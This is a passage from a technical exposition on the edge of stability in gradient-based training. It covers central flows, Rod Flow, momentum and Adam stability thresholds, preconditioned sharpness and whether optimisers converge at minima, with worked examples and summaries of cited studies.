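follows these equations exactly. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley whose sharpness is 100 + 10v, and the last term drives v upwards, into the sharper part. With η = 0.02 the threshold is 100. Each step multiplies x by −(1 + 0.02y) and adds 0.5 − x² to y. The table follows a run that starts at x = 0.1 and v = 0.

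| Step | Size of x | Sharpness on the valley floor | Loss added by the oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.78 | 109.3 | 33 |
| 29 | 1.99 | 99.8 | 197 |
| 36 | 0.52 | 86.6 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.006 | 100.0 | 0.002 |

At first the oscillation is too small to have much effect on the sharpness, which climbs by about 0.5 per step. By step 22, x² has passed 0.5, so the sharpness starts to fall, but it is still above the threshold of 100, so x keeps growing until step 29, when the loss peaks. The large oscillation then pushes the sharpness well below the threshold. There x shrinks almost to zero, and the sharpness starts to climb again. Real runs show the same spikes in the loss and slow climbs and sudden drops in sharpness.

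S overshoots the threshold further when the oscillation is smaller at the crossing. The second cycle in this example starts with x at 0.006 instead of 0.1, and S reaches about 115. The cycles therefore grow. In the limit of small steps they would repeat exactly, because the two equations then conserve a quantity that resembles an energy.

In real networks the cycles usually shrink while only one eigenvalue is at the edge. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) examines when cycles shrink in a similar two-parameter loss with an extra term ½ζx³, which makes the valley lopsided. The energy of the oscillation falls if ζ² is above 2/9 and rises if it is below. It is an open question why the losses of real networks fall on the side where the oscillation shrinks.

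When a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the fluctuations grow again and persist. Berthier explains that holding several eigenvalues there requires a particular set of variances and covariances among the oscillating directions. A steady oscillation along a single line usually can't produce these, so the direction of the oscillation has to keep changing until the averages match the required values. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the fluctuations in sharpness shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then settled at a larger size after a second reached it.

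### What the self-stabilisation theorem covers

Damian and colleagues compare gradient descent with a reference path that never leaves the stable region. At each step, this path follows the gradient and then moves to the nearest point where S is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. They prove that the real iterates stay close to this path and that their loss is higher than the path's by about x²/η. The loss on the path falls at every step, and this decrease eventually outweighs the bounded amount that the oscillation adds. The training loss can therefore spike and still decrease over long periods.

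The guarantee holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). The length of a cycle scales the same way, so the theorem covers a stretch comparable to a cycle, not a whole run. The theorem also requires that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, that the third and fourth derivatives of the loss are well behaved, and that α is positive all along the reference path. Because this last condition assumes progressive sharpening, the theorem explains why S stays near 2/η but not why it gets there.

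In experiments, the equations held for longer than the proof guarantees. They predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the reference path for a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer, all trained with squared error. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled at the predicted size. With logistic loss, the condition on the fourth derivative often failed, so Damian and colleagues had to use a more general set of equations.

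### The central flow

The individual bounces are hard to follow, especially when several eigenvalues interact, but the long-run path depends on them only through an average. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and their co-authors average the gradient expansion over the oscillation. The term in x drops out because x averages to zero. The term in x² stays, and if σ² is the average of x², the averaged parameters follow

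dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where one unit of t corresponds to one step. To find σ², they use the observation that S stays at 2/η. Along this path S changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²‖∇S‖²), which is zero only if

σ² = 2α/‖∇S‖²

This is the balance point of the two-variable system. In the numerical example it equals 0.5, and the mean of x² over the 64 steps of the cycle is also 0.50, although individual values range from 0.00003 to 3.9. The two agree because the sharpness ended the cycle where it began, so the downward pushes must have cancelled the steady upward push over the cycle.

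Substituting σ² gives the central flow for one eigenvalue at the edge:

dθ/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S]

The bracket is the gradient with its component along ∇S removed, so the parameters move downhill along a surface of constant sharpness. Below the edge, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. If gradient flow would start to reduce the sharpness, σ² becomes zero and the path leaves the edge. When several eigenvalues are at the edge, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue rises above 2/η, the parameters oscillate only in directions whose curvature is exactly 2/η, and no variance is negative.

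The central flow also predicts the size of the oscillation, so it can predict the smoothed training loss, which is L(θ) plus the sum of the oscillation's variances divided by η. L(θ) never rises along the flow, so the central flow separates steady progress from the temporary increase in loss caused by oscillation.

### How well the central flow predicts real runs

Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting points on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer classified a subset of CIFAR-10, while an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. In most of these runs, the central flow's parameters stayed close to those of gradient descent, whereas gradient flow moved far from them after training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the network's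 outputs. In one Vision Transformer, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. Later, while three eigenvalues were at the edge, the central flow correctly predicted the average squared oscillation along each direction, although the oscillations looked erratic.

The approximation got worse in several conditions:

- At larger learning rates, the error accumulated faster. Some runs at very large learning rates diverged in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
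- With ReLU activations or max pooling, which put kinks in the loss, the match often broke down. It deteriorated gradually as the experimenters changed a smooth activation into ReLU.
- Large spikes threw the real run off the predicted path.
- Where terms beyond third order mattered, the flow gave the oscillation the wrong size, and errors built up. This problem and the spikes were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

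The networks were small because simulating the flow requires repeatedly estimating the top eigenvectors and the gradients of their eigenvalues. All training was full-batch.

These limits may help explain the gap that Lee and Lee measured between sharpness and 2/η. Their network used cross-entropy, and the largest gaps occurred at high learning rates, where the central flow is least reliable. Where sharpness is measured also matters, because the central-flow plots give the Hessian eigenvalues at midpoints between iterates, and sharpness can be higher at the iterates. In the two-parameter example, sharpness is 103.6 at the end of the largest swing and 99.8 at the centre.

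The central flow assumes that S does not exceed 2/η, so its success cannot explain why S stays within that limit. It derives the averaged path from the limit. Berthier derives the limit's effect in a more basic way, by writing the loss as a steep valley plus a weak slope along its floor. As the slope becomes weaker, gradient descent approaches the central flow. This derivation is not a proof, because it matches terms of each order without bounding the errors. It also still assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region.

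Berthier also gives a case where this assumption fails. If nothing pushes the parameters along u, the oscillation becomes exponentially small before S reaches the threshold. S then climbs far above 2/η before the oscillation grows back, and the correction is so strong that the run diverges. Survival at the edge therefore seems to need a small, persistent disturbance along u, which noise, rounding errors or a slight tilt of the valley can supply.

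In other models, the stabilisation emerges from the equations. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the centre, direction and size of the oscillation with three coupled equations. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, and the centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. Nothing in the equations caps the sharpness, yet it settles at 2/η after an overshoot and a few damped swings, as in real runs. Simulating the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod, and it performed about as well as the central flow in the paper's tests. Regis and Chewi warn that in large networks the gradient sometimes jumps by orders of magnitude, which no smooth model can reproduce.

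### Two-step orbits and bifurcations

Another line of work looks at every second iterate, which removes the sign changes, and studies where the remaining slow motion ends. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) analysed a network of four layers with one weight each, trained to make the product of the weights equal 1. The weights start as a, b, a, b, and each pair stays equal during training, so the loss depends only on a²b². The minima lie on the curve ab = 1, and sharpness varies along it.

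Let e = ab − 1, and let s be the position along the curve, with s = 0 at the minimum whose sharpness is exactly 2/η and positive s on the sharper side. Over two steps, approximately,

- s changes by −4η^(3/2)e²
- e changes by 8√η·se − 16e³

The first line is the third-order effect again: the oscillation lowers sharpness in proportion to its square. The first part of the second line makes the oscillation grow when S is above the threshold. The new part, −16e³, limits this growth. If s stayed fixed at a small positive value, e² would settle at ½√η·s and the weights would alternate between two points indefinitely. But s drifts slowly down, so the two points move closer until they meet at a minimum whose sharpness is just below the threshold.

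Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a learning rate η, the final sharpness lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η from a sizeable region of starting points. The proof applies only when η is below about 1/8,000,000, but their simulations showed the same behaviour at η = 0.2.

The cubic term also explains a difference between deep and shallow models. A product of only two weights has no cubic term, and the approximate path traces part of an ellipse around the point s = 0, so a run that starts above the threshold ends about as far below it. The catapult model, which also multiplies two sets of weights, overshoots in the same way.

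Farther above the threshold, the alternation between two points also becomes unstable. With s held fixed, the two-step rule for e is a simple polynomial map, like the logistic map of chaos theory. As s increases, the cycle doubles in length repeatedly until the motion becomes chaotic. A run that starts in the chaotic range can oscillate chaotically, pass back through the doublings as s falls, and still converge next to the edge. The boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is a fractal, which is why Zhu and colleagues could prove only a local result.

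They compared the four-weight model with a five-layer network trained on 50 images with η = 0.01. After 18,500 steps the network's sharpness was 199.97, just below the threshold of 200, and the last part of its path was close to a parabola, as in the model. They chose a problem with two classes so that one eigenvalue would be much larger than the others. The theorem explains why such a run ends so close to the threshold, but not how sharpness rises to it, because the theorem's starting points already have sharpness above the threshold.

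### Is training forced towards 2/η?

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) sets out to explain the arrival. Litman defines a function of two points, the edge coupling:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Setting its gradient with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), which is one step of gradient descent. If the gradient with respect to θ′ is also zero, a second step returns to θ. The critical points are therefore the fixed points of gradient descent and its two-step orbits. Regis (2026) points out in *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* that the two-step orbits move when η changes, while the fixed points stay where they are.

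The argument for forcing uses the exact formula for the change in loss over one step. Let dₜ be the step and κₜ the curvature along it, the weighted average that appears in that formula. Adding up the formula over a run gives

Σ‖dₜ‖²(2/η − κₜ) = 2(L_start − L_end)

The right-hand side is bounded if the loss has a lower limit. If the sum of squared step lengths also grows without limit, the average of κ, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. Litman concludes that this forces training towards the threshold from any starting point, and reports finding the predicted convergence in runs at four learning rates.

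The equation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the condition about the squared steps. For example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 on a one-parameter quadratic with curvature 5 has a threshold of 20. Each step halves x, so from x = 1 the squared steps add up to only 1/3 and the loss falls by 2.5 in total. The equation then gives an average curvature of 20 − 5/(1/3) = 5, which is the curvature of the quadratic. The sum of squared steps keeps growing when the parameters oscillate without making net progress, which is typical of a run already at the threshold. For a run that starts in a flat region, the argument still needs progressive sharpening to bring it there.

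Moreover, κ approaches 2/η, rather than S. S is at least κ somewhere along each step, so the equation can give a lower bound on the highest sharpness in a run. It gives no upper bound, so the sharpness could still be well above the threshold. Litman also shows that if the curvature along the steps stays above 2/η by a fixed margin, the steps grow geometrically, which is impossible on a bounded path. But this argument assumes that the path is bounded, which an explanation of survival has to establish.

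The edge coupling helps relate the other models to one another. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) rewrites it as a function of the midpoint of two iterates and half the displacement between them. Moving the midpoint downhill on this function and the half-displacement uphill gives a version of Rod Flow, in which the oscillation grows wherever curvature exceeds 2/η and the midpoint moves to reduce the average loss at the two iterates. Replacing the loss with a local quadratic approximation, and requiring the oscillation to keep the curvature at or below 2/η, gives the central flow.

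Rod Flow averages out only the alternation from step to step and keeps the slower rise and fall of the oscillation, while the central flow averages over both. In experiments, both models followed gradient descent through the transition to the edge of stability. This version of Rod Flow also corrects an error in the original version, which Marion had criticised for missing the self-stabilisation at the onset.

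### The path along the edge

The constraint on sharpness changes where training goes. Berthier gives an example with a steep direction and a two-dimensional valley floor. Sharpness on the floor is 3 plus the distance from its centre, and a weak slope pushes the parameters steadily east. Gradient flow would keep moving east forever, into sharper and sharper regions. With η = 0.3, gradient descent is stable only where sharpness is below 2/η ≈ 6.67, so the stable region of the floor is a disc of radius 3.67. The parameters move east until they reach the edge of the disc, then slide along it towards its easternmost point, where the slope pushes straight outwards and the averaged motion stops.

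Neural networks have far more directions in which to move. With one eigenvalue at the edge, the constraint removes a single direction from the averaged motion, so most of the gradient's other components can still reduce the loss. At any point, the loss falls no faster along the central flow than along gradient flow with the same η, because the constraint removes part of the gradient. But a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge would slow movement in every direction, so crossing the threshold can still save a lot of time.

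The learning rate therefore sets the speed of a full-batch run and, once sharpness reaches the threshold, also determines which region of parameter space training can enter. Doubling η doubles the speed and halves the largest sharpness that the averaged path can have. Cutting η during training lets the path enter sharper regions, which explains why S began to rise at once when Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run. Two runs from the same initial weights can reach different solutions solely because their learning rates differ, and following gradient flow more accurately would reproduce neither path.

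## How do momentum and adaptive step sizes move the threshold?

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable where the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. Most people train networks with optimisers that also use earlier gradients. Momentum methods accumulate past gradients, so the parameters move faster in directions where successive gradients have the same sign. Adaptive methods such as Adam also track the typical size of each parameter's gradient and use it to set that parameter's step size. Momentum can move the threshold by a factor of ten or more. With adaptive step sizes, the threshold applies to a different measure of curvature.

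### Putting the memory into the state

The Jacobian test covers an optimiser with memory once the memory is part of the state. Heavy-ball momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients, in which a gradient's weight shrinks by a factor β at every step:

mₜ₊₁ = βmₜ + ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ₊₁

The state is the pair (θ, m), and at a fixed point both the gradient and m are zero. With p parameters, the Jacobian of the update is a 2p × 2p matrix, but it splits into p small blocks, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, let x be the displacement and m the memory. One step changes them to

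x′ = (1 − ηλ)x − ηβm

m′ = λx + βm

The eigenvalues z of this 2 × 2 block solve

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0

The block is stable if both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Their product is β, so complex roots each have absolute value √β, which is below 1. The block can therefore become unstable only when a real root reaches 1 or −1. Setting z = 1 gives ηλ = 0, the flat direction again, and setting z = −1 gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. Heavy ball is therefore stable up to a sharpness of 2(1+β)/η.

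The threshold is higher than 2/η because alternating gradients partly cancel in the sum. If the gradient is g now, was −g one step ago and g the step before, the memory m is g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1+β). With β = 0.9, the step is about half as long as in gradient descent. Nesterov momentum, a variant that steps along ∇L + βm instead of m, gives the latest gradient more weight. For an alternating gradient, ∇L + βm equals (1+2β)/(1+β) times g, so the threshold is 2(1+β)/(η(1+2β)). The same method gives thresholds for sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a point slightly uphill of the current one.

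These thresholds describe long-run behaviour, and a displacement can grow a good deal before it settles. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, calculated the size of the oscillation exactly at the threshold when the optimiser starts with no momentum. Heavy ball settles into a two-step oscillation (1+β)/(1−β) times as large as the initial displacement, which is 19 times for β = 0.9. Nesterov's oscillation is about half the initial displacement. On a real loss, an oscillation as large as heavy ball's may well leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

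### Matching the learning rates

Many optimisers, including Adam, use an averaged form of momentum:

mₜ₊₁ = βmₜ + (1 − β)∇L(θₜ)

When momentum is an exponential moving average of gradients, the update is heavy ball with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − β, so the threshold becomes 2(1+β)/(η(1−β)). How much momentum appears to raise the threshold, if at all, depends on which learning rates one compares. The effective learning rate is η times the total weight on past gradients, and it determines how fast the parameters move along a steady slope. The table uses β = 0.9.

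| Optimiser | Threshold at η = 0.1 | Total weight on past gradients | Threshold at effective learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Heavy ball | 38 | 10 | 380 |
| Nesterov | 13.6 | 10 | 136 |
| Heavy ball, averaged | 380 | 1 | 380 |
| Nesterov, averaged | 136 | 1 | 136 |

At the same η, Nesterov momentum becomes unstable at a lower curvature than gradient descent, but it moves ten times as fast along a steady slope. When the learning rates are adjusted to give equal speed, Nesterov stays stable up to almost seven times the curvature that gradient descent does, and heavy ball up to 19 times. Comparing how flat two optimisers' solutions are at the same learning rate therefore means little unless we know which form of momentum each used.

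### A condition for any fixed memory

Lee and Lee extend the calculation to every optimiser whose step is a fixed weighted sum of past gradients. Let qₖ be the weight on the gradient from k steps ago, and look for a motion in which every step multiplies the displacement x by the same number z. The displacement k steps ago was then x/zᵏ, and the gradient was λx/zᵏ. The weighted sum of gradients is λQ(z)x, where

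Q(z) = q₀ + q₁/z + q₂/z² + …

The step takes x to x − ηλQ(z)x, which must equal zx, so

z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0

Each solution z describes a pattern of motion in which the displacement is multiplied by z at each step, with the optimiser's memory of past displacements producing the step that continues the pattern. The optimiser is stable if every such pattern shrinks, which means that all solutions lie inside the unit circle. Q(1) is the weight the optimiser gives to a steady gradient, and Q(−1) is the weight it gives to one that alternates in sign. If the first root to leave the circle does so at −1, the threshold is 2/(ηQ(−1)). Lee and Lee prove that this holds for heavy ball, for Nesterov and for any mixture of running averages with positive weights.

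The formula for alternating gradients fails for an optimiser that averages the gradients and then averages the result again. Lee and Lee tested one with coefficients 0.7 and 0.85 on a quadratic with curvature 1. The formula gives a maximum stable learning rate of about 140, but the runs became unstable just above 0.68, as the general condition predicts. Plain gradient descent is stable on this quadratic at learning rates up to 2. Averaging twice delays the response to new gradients, so the parameters keep moving in the same direction for several steps after passing the minimum, and the instability is a slow oscillation with a period of about 23 steps. Momentum can therefore lower the threshold as well as raise it, even at the same effective learning rate.

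### Freezing the preconditioner

RMSProp, the simplest widely used adaptive method, keeps a running average ν of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by its square root. With g for the gradient, and all operations applied to each parameter separately,

νₜ₊₁ = β₂νₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ/(√νₜ₊₁ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam uses the same equations but replaces g in the second line with averaged momentum, whose coefficient is β₁. The preconditioner P is the diagonal matrix with entries √ν + ε.

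Since ν depends on the gradients, the step is no longer a fixed weighted sum of them, so Lee and Lee's condition doesn't apply directly. The usual workaround is to hold P at its current value. For RMSProp, the Jacobian of the update is then I − ηP⁻¹H. P⁻¹H is not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), which is the Hessian after rescaling each parameter. The largest of these eigenvalues is the preconditioned sharpness. For stability, it must stay below 2/η for RMSProp and below 2(1+β₁)/(η(1−β₁)) for Adam, which is 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9. With a single parameter and negligible ε, the preconditioned sharpness is λ/√ν, so it is 50 when the curvature is 100 and the gradient is typically about 2.

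An early analysis, *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021), left out momentum. It held the preconditioner fixed and derived a limit of 2/η, but Adam's measured values did not fit that limit. The paper instead drew a line at 40/η, close to the limit of 38/η for averaged momentum.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, added the momentum factor and tested the resulting threshold. They first took ν from the middle of an Adam run and trained the same network from scratch with ν frozen. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off, and ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too. Then they let Adam update ν as usual. The preconditioned sharpness again settled near the predicted value for various η and β₁, and for β₂ from 0.9 to 0.999. The agreement at β₂ = 0.9 is the most surprising,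 because ν then depends mainly on the last ten or so gradients and is far from frozen. They found the same in three convolutional networks. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

When the preconditioner could adapt, ordinary sharpness kept rising at the edge, unlike when it was frozen. At a small learning rate, Cohen and colleagues saw a repeating cycle. The preconditioned sharpness crosses the threshold, the parameters start to oscillate, and the large gradients increase ν. The larger ν lowers the preconditioned sharpness until the oscillation dies down, while the Hessian hardly changes. At a larger learning rate the sharpness also fell, much as in a catapult. Adam therefore ended in sharper regions when η or β₂ was small, and at comparable training speeds its solutions were generally much sharper than those of gradient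 descent with momentum. The edge of stability limits the sharpness of Adam's solutions only loosely, because the preconditioner can adapt to higher curvature.

Tests of Rod Flow support the same thresholds. Regis and Chewi extended the model to eight optimisers by adding the momentum to the coordinates of the rod, since momentum and parameters change direction together. They left ν out of the rod because squaring the gradients removes their alternating sign. For Adam on three small image classifiers, the model's preconditioned sharpness settled at the predicted threshold, and the centre of the rod stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the real run than a flow without oscillations. These runs used β₁ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The model follows training less accurately when momentum is stronger, possibly because the iterates then repeat every four steps instead of two. The tests are therefore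 weaker evidence for the usual β₁ of 0.9.

### Why RMSProp can gain from oscillating

The feedback through ν also affects how fast RMSProp trains. Cohen, Damian and their co-authors analysed this with the central flow, which averages over the oscillation. The argument is simplest for a version of RMSProp with a single ν, the running average of the squared length of the whole gradient. Its effective step size is η/√ν, and at the edge this equals 2/S. If σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, the averaged path is

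dθ/dt = −(2/S)[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

For plain gradient descent, σ² takes whatever value holds S at 2/η. Here ν can adjust instead. Once ν has settled, it equals the average squared length of the gradient, ‖∇L‖² + S²σ², while the edge condition requires √ν = ηS/2. Together these give

σ² = η²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/S²

When the oscillation makes up most of the gradient, σ² is close to η²/4, and the path becomes

dθ/dt ≈ −(2/S)[∇L + (η²/8)∇S]

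The step size is now 2/S, whatever the value of η. The learning rate only sets the strength of the second term, which pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, where 2/S is larger. The oscillations thus move RMSProp to regions where it can take longer steps, an effect that Cohen, Damian and their co-authors call acceleration via regularisation. Regis and Chewi point out that a larger ν makes the effective step smaller at first, and that the benefit outweighs this drawback only over a longer stretch of training.

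In the formula, the push towards low sharpness is proportional to η², which is consistent with the finding that Adam reaches sharper solutions at small learning rates. The formula does not describe the effect of β₂, because it assumes that ν has already settled.

### What happens at an exact minimum

The frozen preconditioner is a good approximation over a short stretch of training, but it gives the wrong answer to whether Adam can settle at a minimum. There the gradient is zero, so ν decays to zero and every entry of P shrinks to ε. Near the minimum, the squared gradient is too small to matter to first order. ν simply shrinks by a factor β₂ per step, and the displacement and momentum follow averaged heavy ball with step size η/ε. The minimum is therefore stable only if

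λ < 2(1+β₁)ε/(η(1−β₁))

for every curvature λ. With the commonly recommended values η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is 0.00038. For RMSProp with the same η and ε it is 0.00002. Networks typically have sharpness in the tens or hundreds, so practically every minimum they might reach is an unstable fixed point of Adam.

The limit depends on where ε is placed. *Local Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimizers* (Bock and Weiß, 2021) treats Adam as a dynamical system and derives conditions under which it converges from starting points near a minimum. Its version of Adam divides by √(ν + ε), which avoids the kink in √ν at zero. At the minimum, where ν is zero, the divisor is then √ε = 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, and the limit rises to 3.8. Bock and Weiß consider the numerical difference between the two versions marginal, which is reasonable while ν is much larger than ε, but at the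 minimum the limits differ by a factor of 10,000.

If Adam does not settle at the minimum, it has to go somewhere else. Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, found two-step cycles even on the quadratic ½cx². Their existence is easy to check when ε is negligible. Suppose x alternates between w and −w. The squared gradient is always c²w², so √ν = cw. The averaged momentum has size cw(1−β₁)/(1+β₁), and dividing by √ν removes the curvature, which leaves a step of length η(1−β₁)/(1+β₁). The step has to take x from w to −w, a distance of 2w, so

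w = η(1−β₁)/(2(1+β₁))

Steeper quadratics have the same cycle. On this cycle, the preconditioned curvature is c/√ν = 1/w, which equals 2(1+β₁)/(η(1−β₁)), the threshold for the frozen preconditioner. The frozen calculation therefore incorrectly predicts where Adam comes to rest, but correctly predicts the level at which the preconditioned curvature stays while Adam keeps moving.

Bock and Weiß found that the stability of this two-step cycle depends only on β₁ and β₂. With η = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5, a run that started 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the minimum moved away and ended alternating between 0.1667 and −0.1667, matching the formula. When β₁ and β₂ are both near 1, as in practice, the two-step cycle is also unstable. At the recommended settings and a curvature of 10, above the limit of 3.8 for their version, the parameter reached zero, then left it and entered a longer cycle. When they varied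 the learning rate with ε = 10⁻⁶, the minimum lost stability at η = 0.0038, the value their bound gives.

On a quadratic, this failure to converge does little harm. At the recommended settings w is about 0.000026, and lowering η shrinks the cycle in proportion. In a network the same instability can be more disruptive. While the gradients stay small, ν decays. At β₂ = 0.999, √ν halves in about 1,400 steps, so the effective step size doubles. Eventually the step size reaches the threshold, the loss spikes, and the large gradients raise ν again. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) combines the momentum and preconditioner factors in one stability condition and links spikes to violations of it.

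How often this happens depends on how many past steps the momentum and ν average over. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, varied the corresponding decay rates, β₁ and β₂, in six small tasks, including arithmetic, text prediction and image classification. Spikes occurred when β₂ was too close to 1 for the given β₁. At the boundary, 1 − β₂ was roughly proportional to 1 − β₁ in these tasks, but to (1 − β₁)³ on a quadratic. At β₁ = 0.9, their fitted formulas put the onset of spikes at β₂ ≈ 0.73 for a small Transformer learning modular division, but at about 0.987 for the quadratic.

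The quadratic model works poorly here because the loss can stop being close to quadratic within a single step. Tang and colleagues found that when a classifier is confident, cross-entropy is close to quadratic only in a narrow region around the minimum, sometimes no wider than a typical Adam step, and rises much more steeply outside it. One-dimensional losses that grow faster than x² reproduced the roughly proportional boundary, although nobody has fully derived that boundary. The Hessian at the current point can therefore underestimate the curvature along Adam's next step.

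### How close do real runs come to the predicted edge?

In the full-batch study that gave the ratios for plain gradient descent, Lee and Lee also trained the network with 13 other optimisers, at five learning rates each. For some of these optimisers, the table gives the lowest and highest median ratios of sharpness (preconditioned where necessary) to the predicted threshold. AMSGrad is a form of Adam whose preconditioner never decreases, and AdaGrad divides the gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

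| Optimiser | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AMSGrad | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Heavy ball | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Adam | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Nesterov | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| RMSProp | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| Double averaging (0.4 and 0.7) | 0.98 | 2.65 |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 | 21.07 |

The prediction works well for Adam and heavy ball, which use a single running average with β = 0.9. The ratios were higher for RMSProp and AdaGrad, which have no momentum, and plain gradient descent also exceeded its threshold at most learning rates. Cohen and colleagues, using the same network design and data, had reported that RMSProp and AdaGrad settle at or just above the threshold.

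The AdaGrad figure of 21.07 is weak evidence against them. Lee and Lee mark their AdaGrad and RMSProp statistics as sparse. The overall AdaGrad figure uses 3 of 350 measurements, and the RMSProp figure uses 12. AdaGrad's divisor also starts near zero and can only grow, so a few early measurements could produce a very high ratio without any lasting equilibrium at that ratio. The ratios for double averaging are harder to dismiss, because they rose steadily from 0.98 to 2.65 as the learning rate increased, and the threshold itself was correct on a quadratic.

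Lee and Lee propose to use κ, the curvature along the step, for these optimisers too. Write the update as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηu. The gradient alone predicts that the loss will fall by η(g·u), and the curvature takes back ½η²κ‖u‖² of this fall. The ratio of the second amount to the first is

ζ = ηκ‖u‖²/(2g·u)

and the loss changes by exactly −η(g·u)(1 − ζ). As long as the step points downhill, the loss rises if ζ exceeds 1 and falls if it is below 1. For plain gradient descent ζ is ηκ/2. The measure needs only the gradient, the step and the change in loss, and took 5 milliseconds per step in their test, against 110 for an estimate of the preconditioned sharpness.

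For the AdaGrad run with a ratio of 21.07, ζ was 1.002. The curvature along its steps was about a twentieth of the maximum, so the steps lay mostly outside the direction of largest preconditioned curvature. Adam's steps did not lie along its direction of largest preconditioned curvature either, but they were also less well aligned with the current gradient than in a pure two-step oscillation. These two effects cancelled, so Adam's ζ of 0.964 was almost equal to its ordinary ratio of 0.960. Agreement with the threshold therefore does not prove that a run is oscillating along the top eigenvector.

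As with plain gradient descent, ζ near 1 means only that the loss changed little compared with the decrease expected from the gradient. For several optimisers, including heavy ball, the reported values fall almost to zero. ζ can also be computed only after the run has taken its steps, whereas the threshold depends only on the optimiser's settings.

The other study by Lee and Lee, in which the sharpness curves of ten optimisers almost coincided below the edge, also tested whether the thresholds put the optimisers in the right order. None of the ten used preconditioning, and the batches of 4,096 images were large enough to avoid the different effect momentum has with small batches. The curves for heavy ball and Nesterov with β = 0.9 separated only when Nesterov reached its lower threshold. At high learning rates each optimiser followed its own predicted edge, and three architectures trained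 with the same optimiser shared one edge.

The table shows where the edge of stability began for five of the optimisers on the fully connected network. The last column is the second column divided by the third, which gives the predicted threshold at that point.

| Optimiser | Threshold × effective learning rate | Effective learning rate where the edge begins | Predicted threshold there |
|---|---|---|---|
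| SGD | 2 | 0.003 | 667 |
| Heavy ball, β = 0.5 | 6 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Heavy ball, β = 0.9 | 38 | 0.05 | 760 |
| Nesterov, β = 0.9 | 13.6 | 0.02 | 679 |
| Double averaging with a 36-step swing | 0.38 | 0.0007 | 541 |

At a given effective learning rate, the ten optimisers' thresholds differ by a factor of 100, yet all ten reached the edge when the predicted threshold was between about 540 and 905. One would expect this if the network determines how sharp it would become without a limit, and the optimiser sets that limit.

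The full-batch ratios do not contradict this, because without preconditioning they went no higher than 2.65, which is small compared with a hundredfold difference in thresholds. The formulas can therefore predict which of two momentum methods will tolerate more sharpness when their thresholds are far apart. If the thresholds differ by less than a factor of about two, the deviations seen in full-batch training are large enough to reverse the order.

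## Which solutions can each optimiser converge to?

Linearising an optimiser's update at a fixed point shows whether the optimiser returns there after a small displacement. If a run has converged, the point it reached almost certainly satisfies the optimiser's stability threshold, so before training starts we can rule out solutions that violate it.

### What must hold at the limit

Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025), in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*, proved this for optimisers of the form

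zₜ₊₁ = Dzₜ − ηg(zₜ)

where z is the optimiser's state, D is an invertible matrix and g is a function with continuous first derivatives. For gradient descent, z is the parameters θ, D is the identity and g is the gradient of the loss. For heavy-ball momentum, z contains the current and the previous parameters, and D combines the two. Let J be the Jacobian of the update. Then for almost every starting state and almost every learning rate η,

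if zₜ converges to z̄, then ρ(J) ≤ 1 at z̄.

Only finitely many learning rates are exceptions. The exceptional starts have zero volume, so a random start avoids them with probability 1.

For gradient descent, the eigenvalues of J are 1 − ηλ, so every eigenvalue λ of the Hessian at the limit must satisfy

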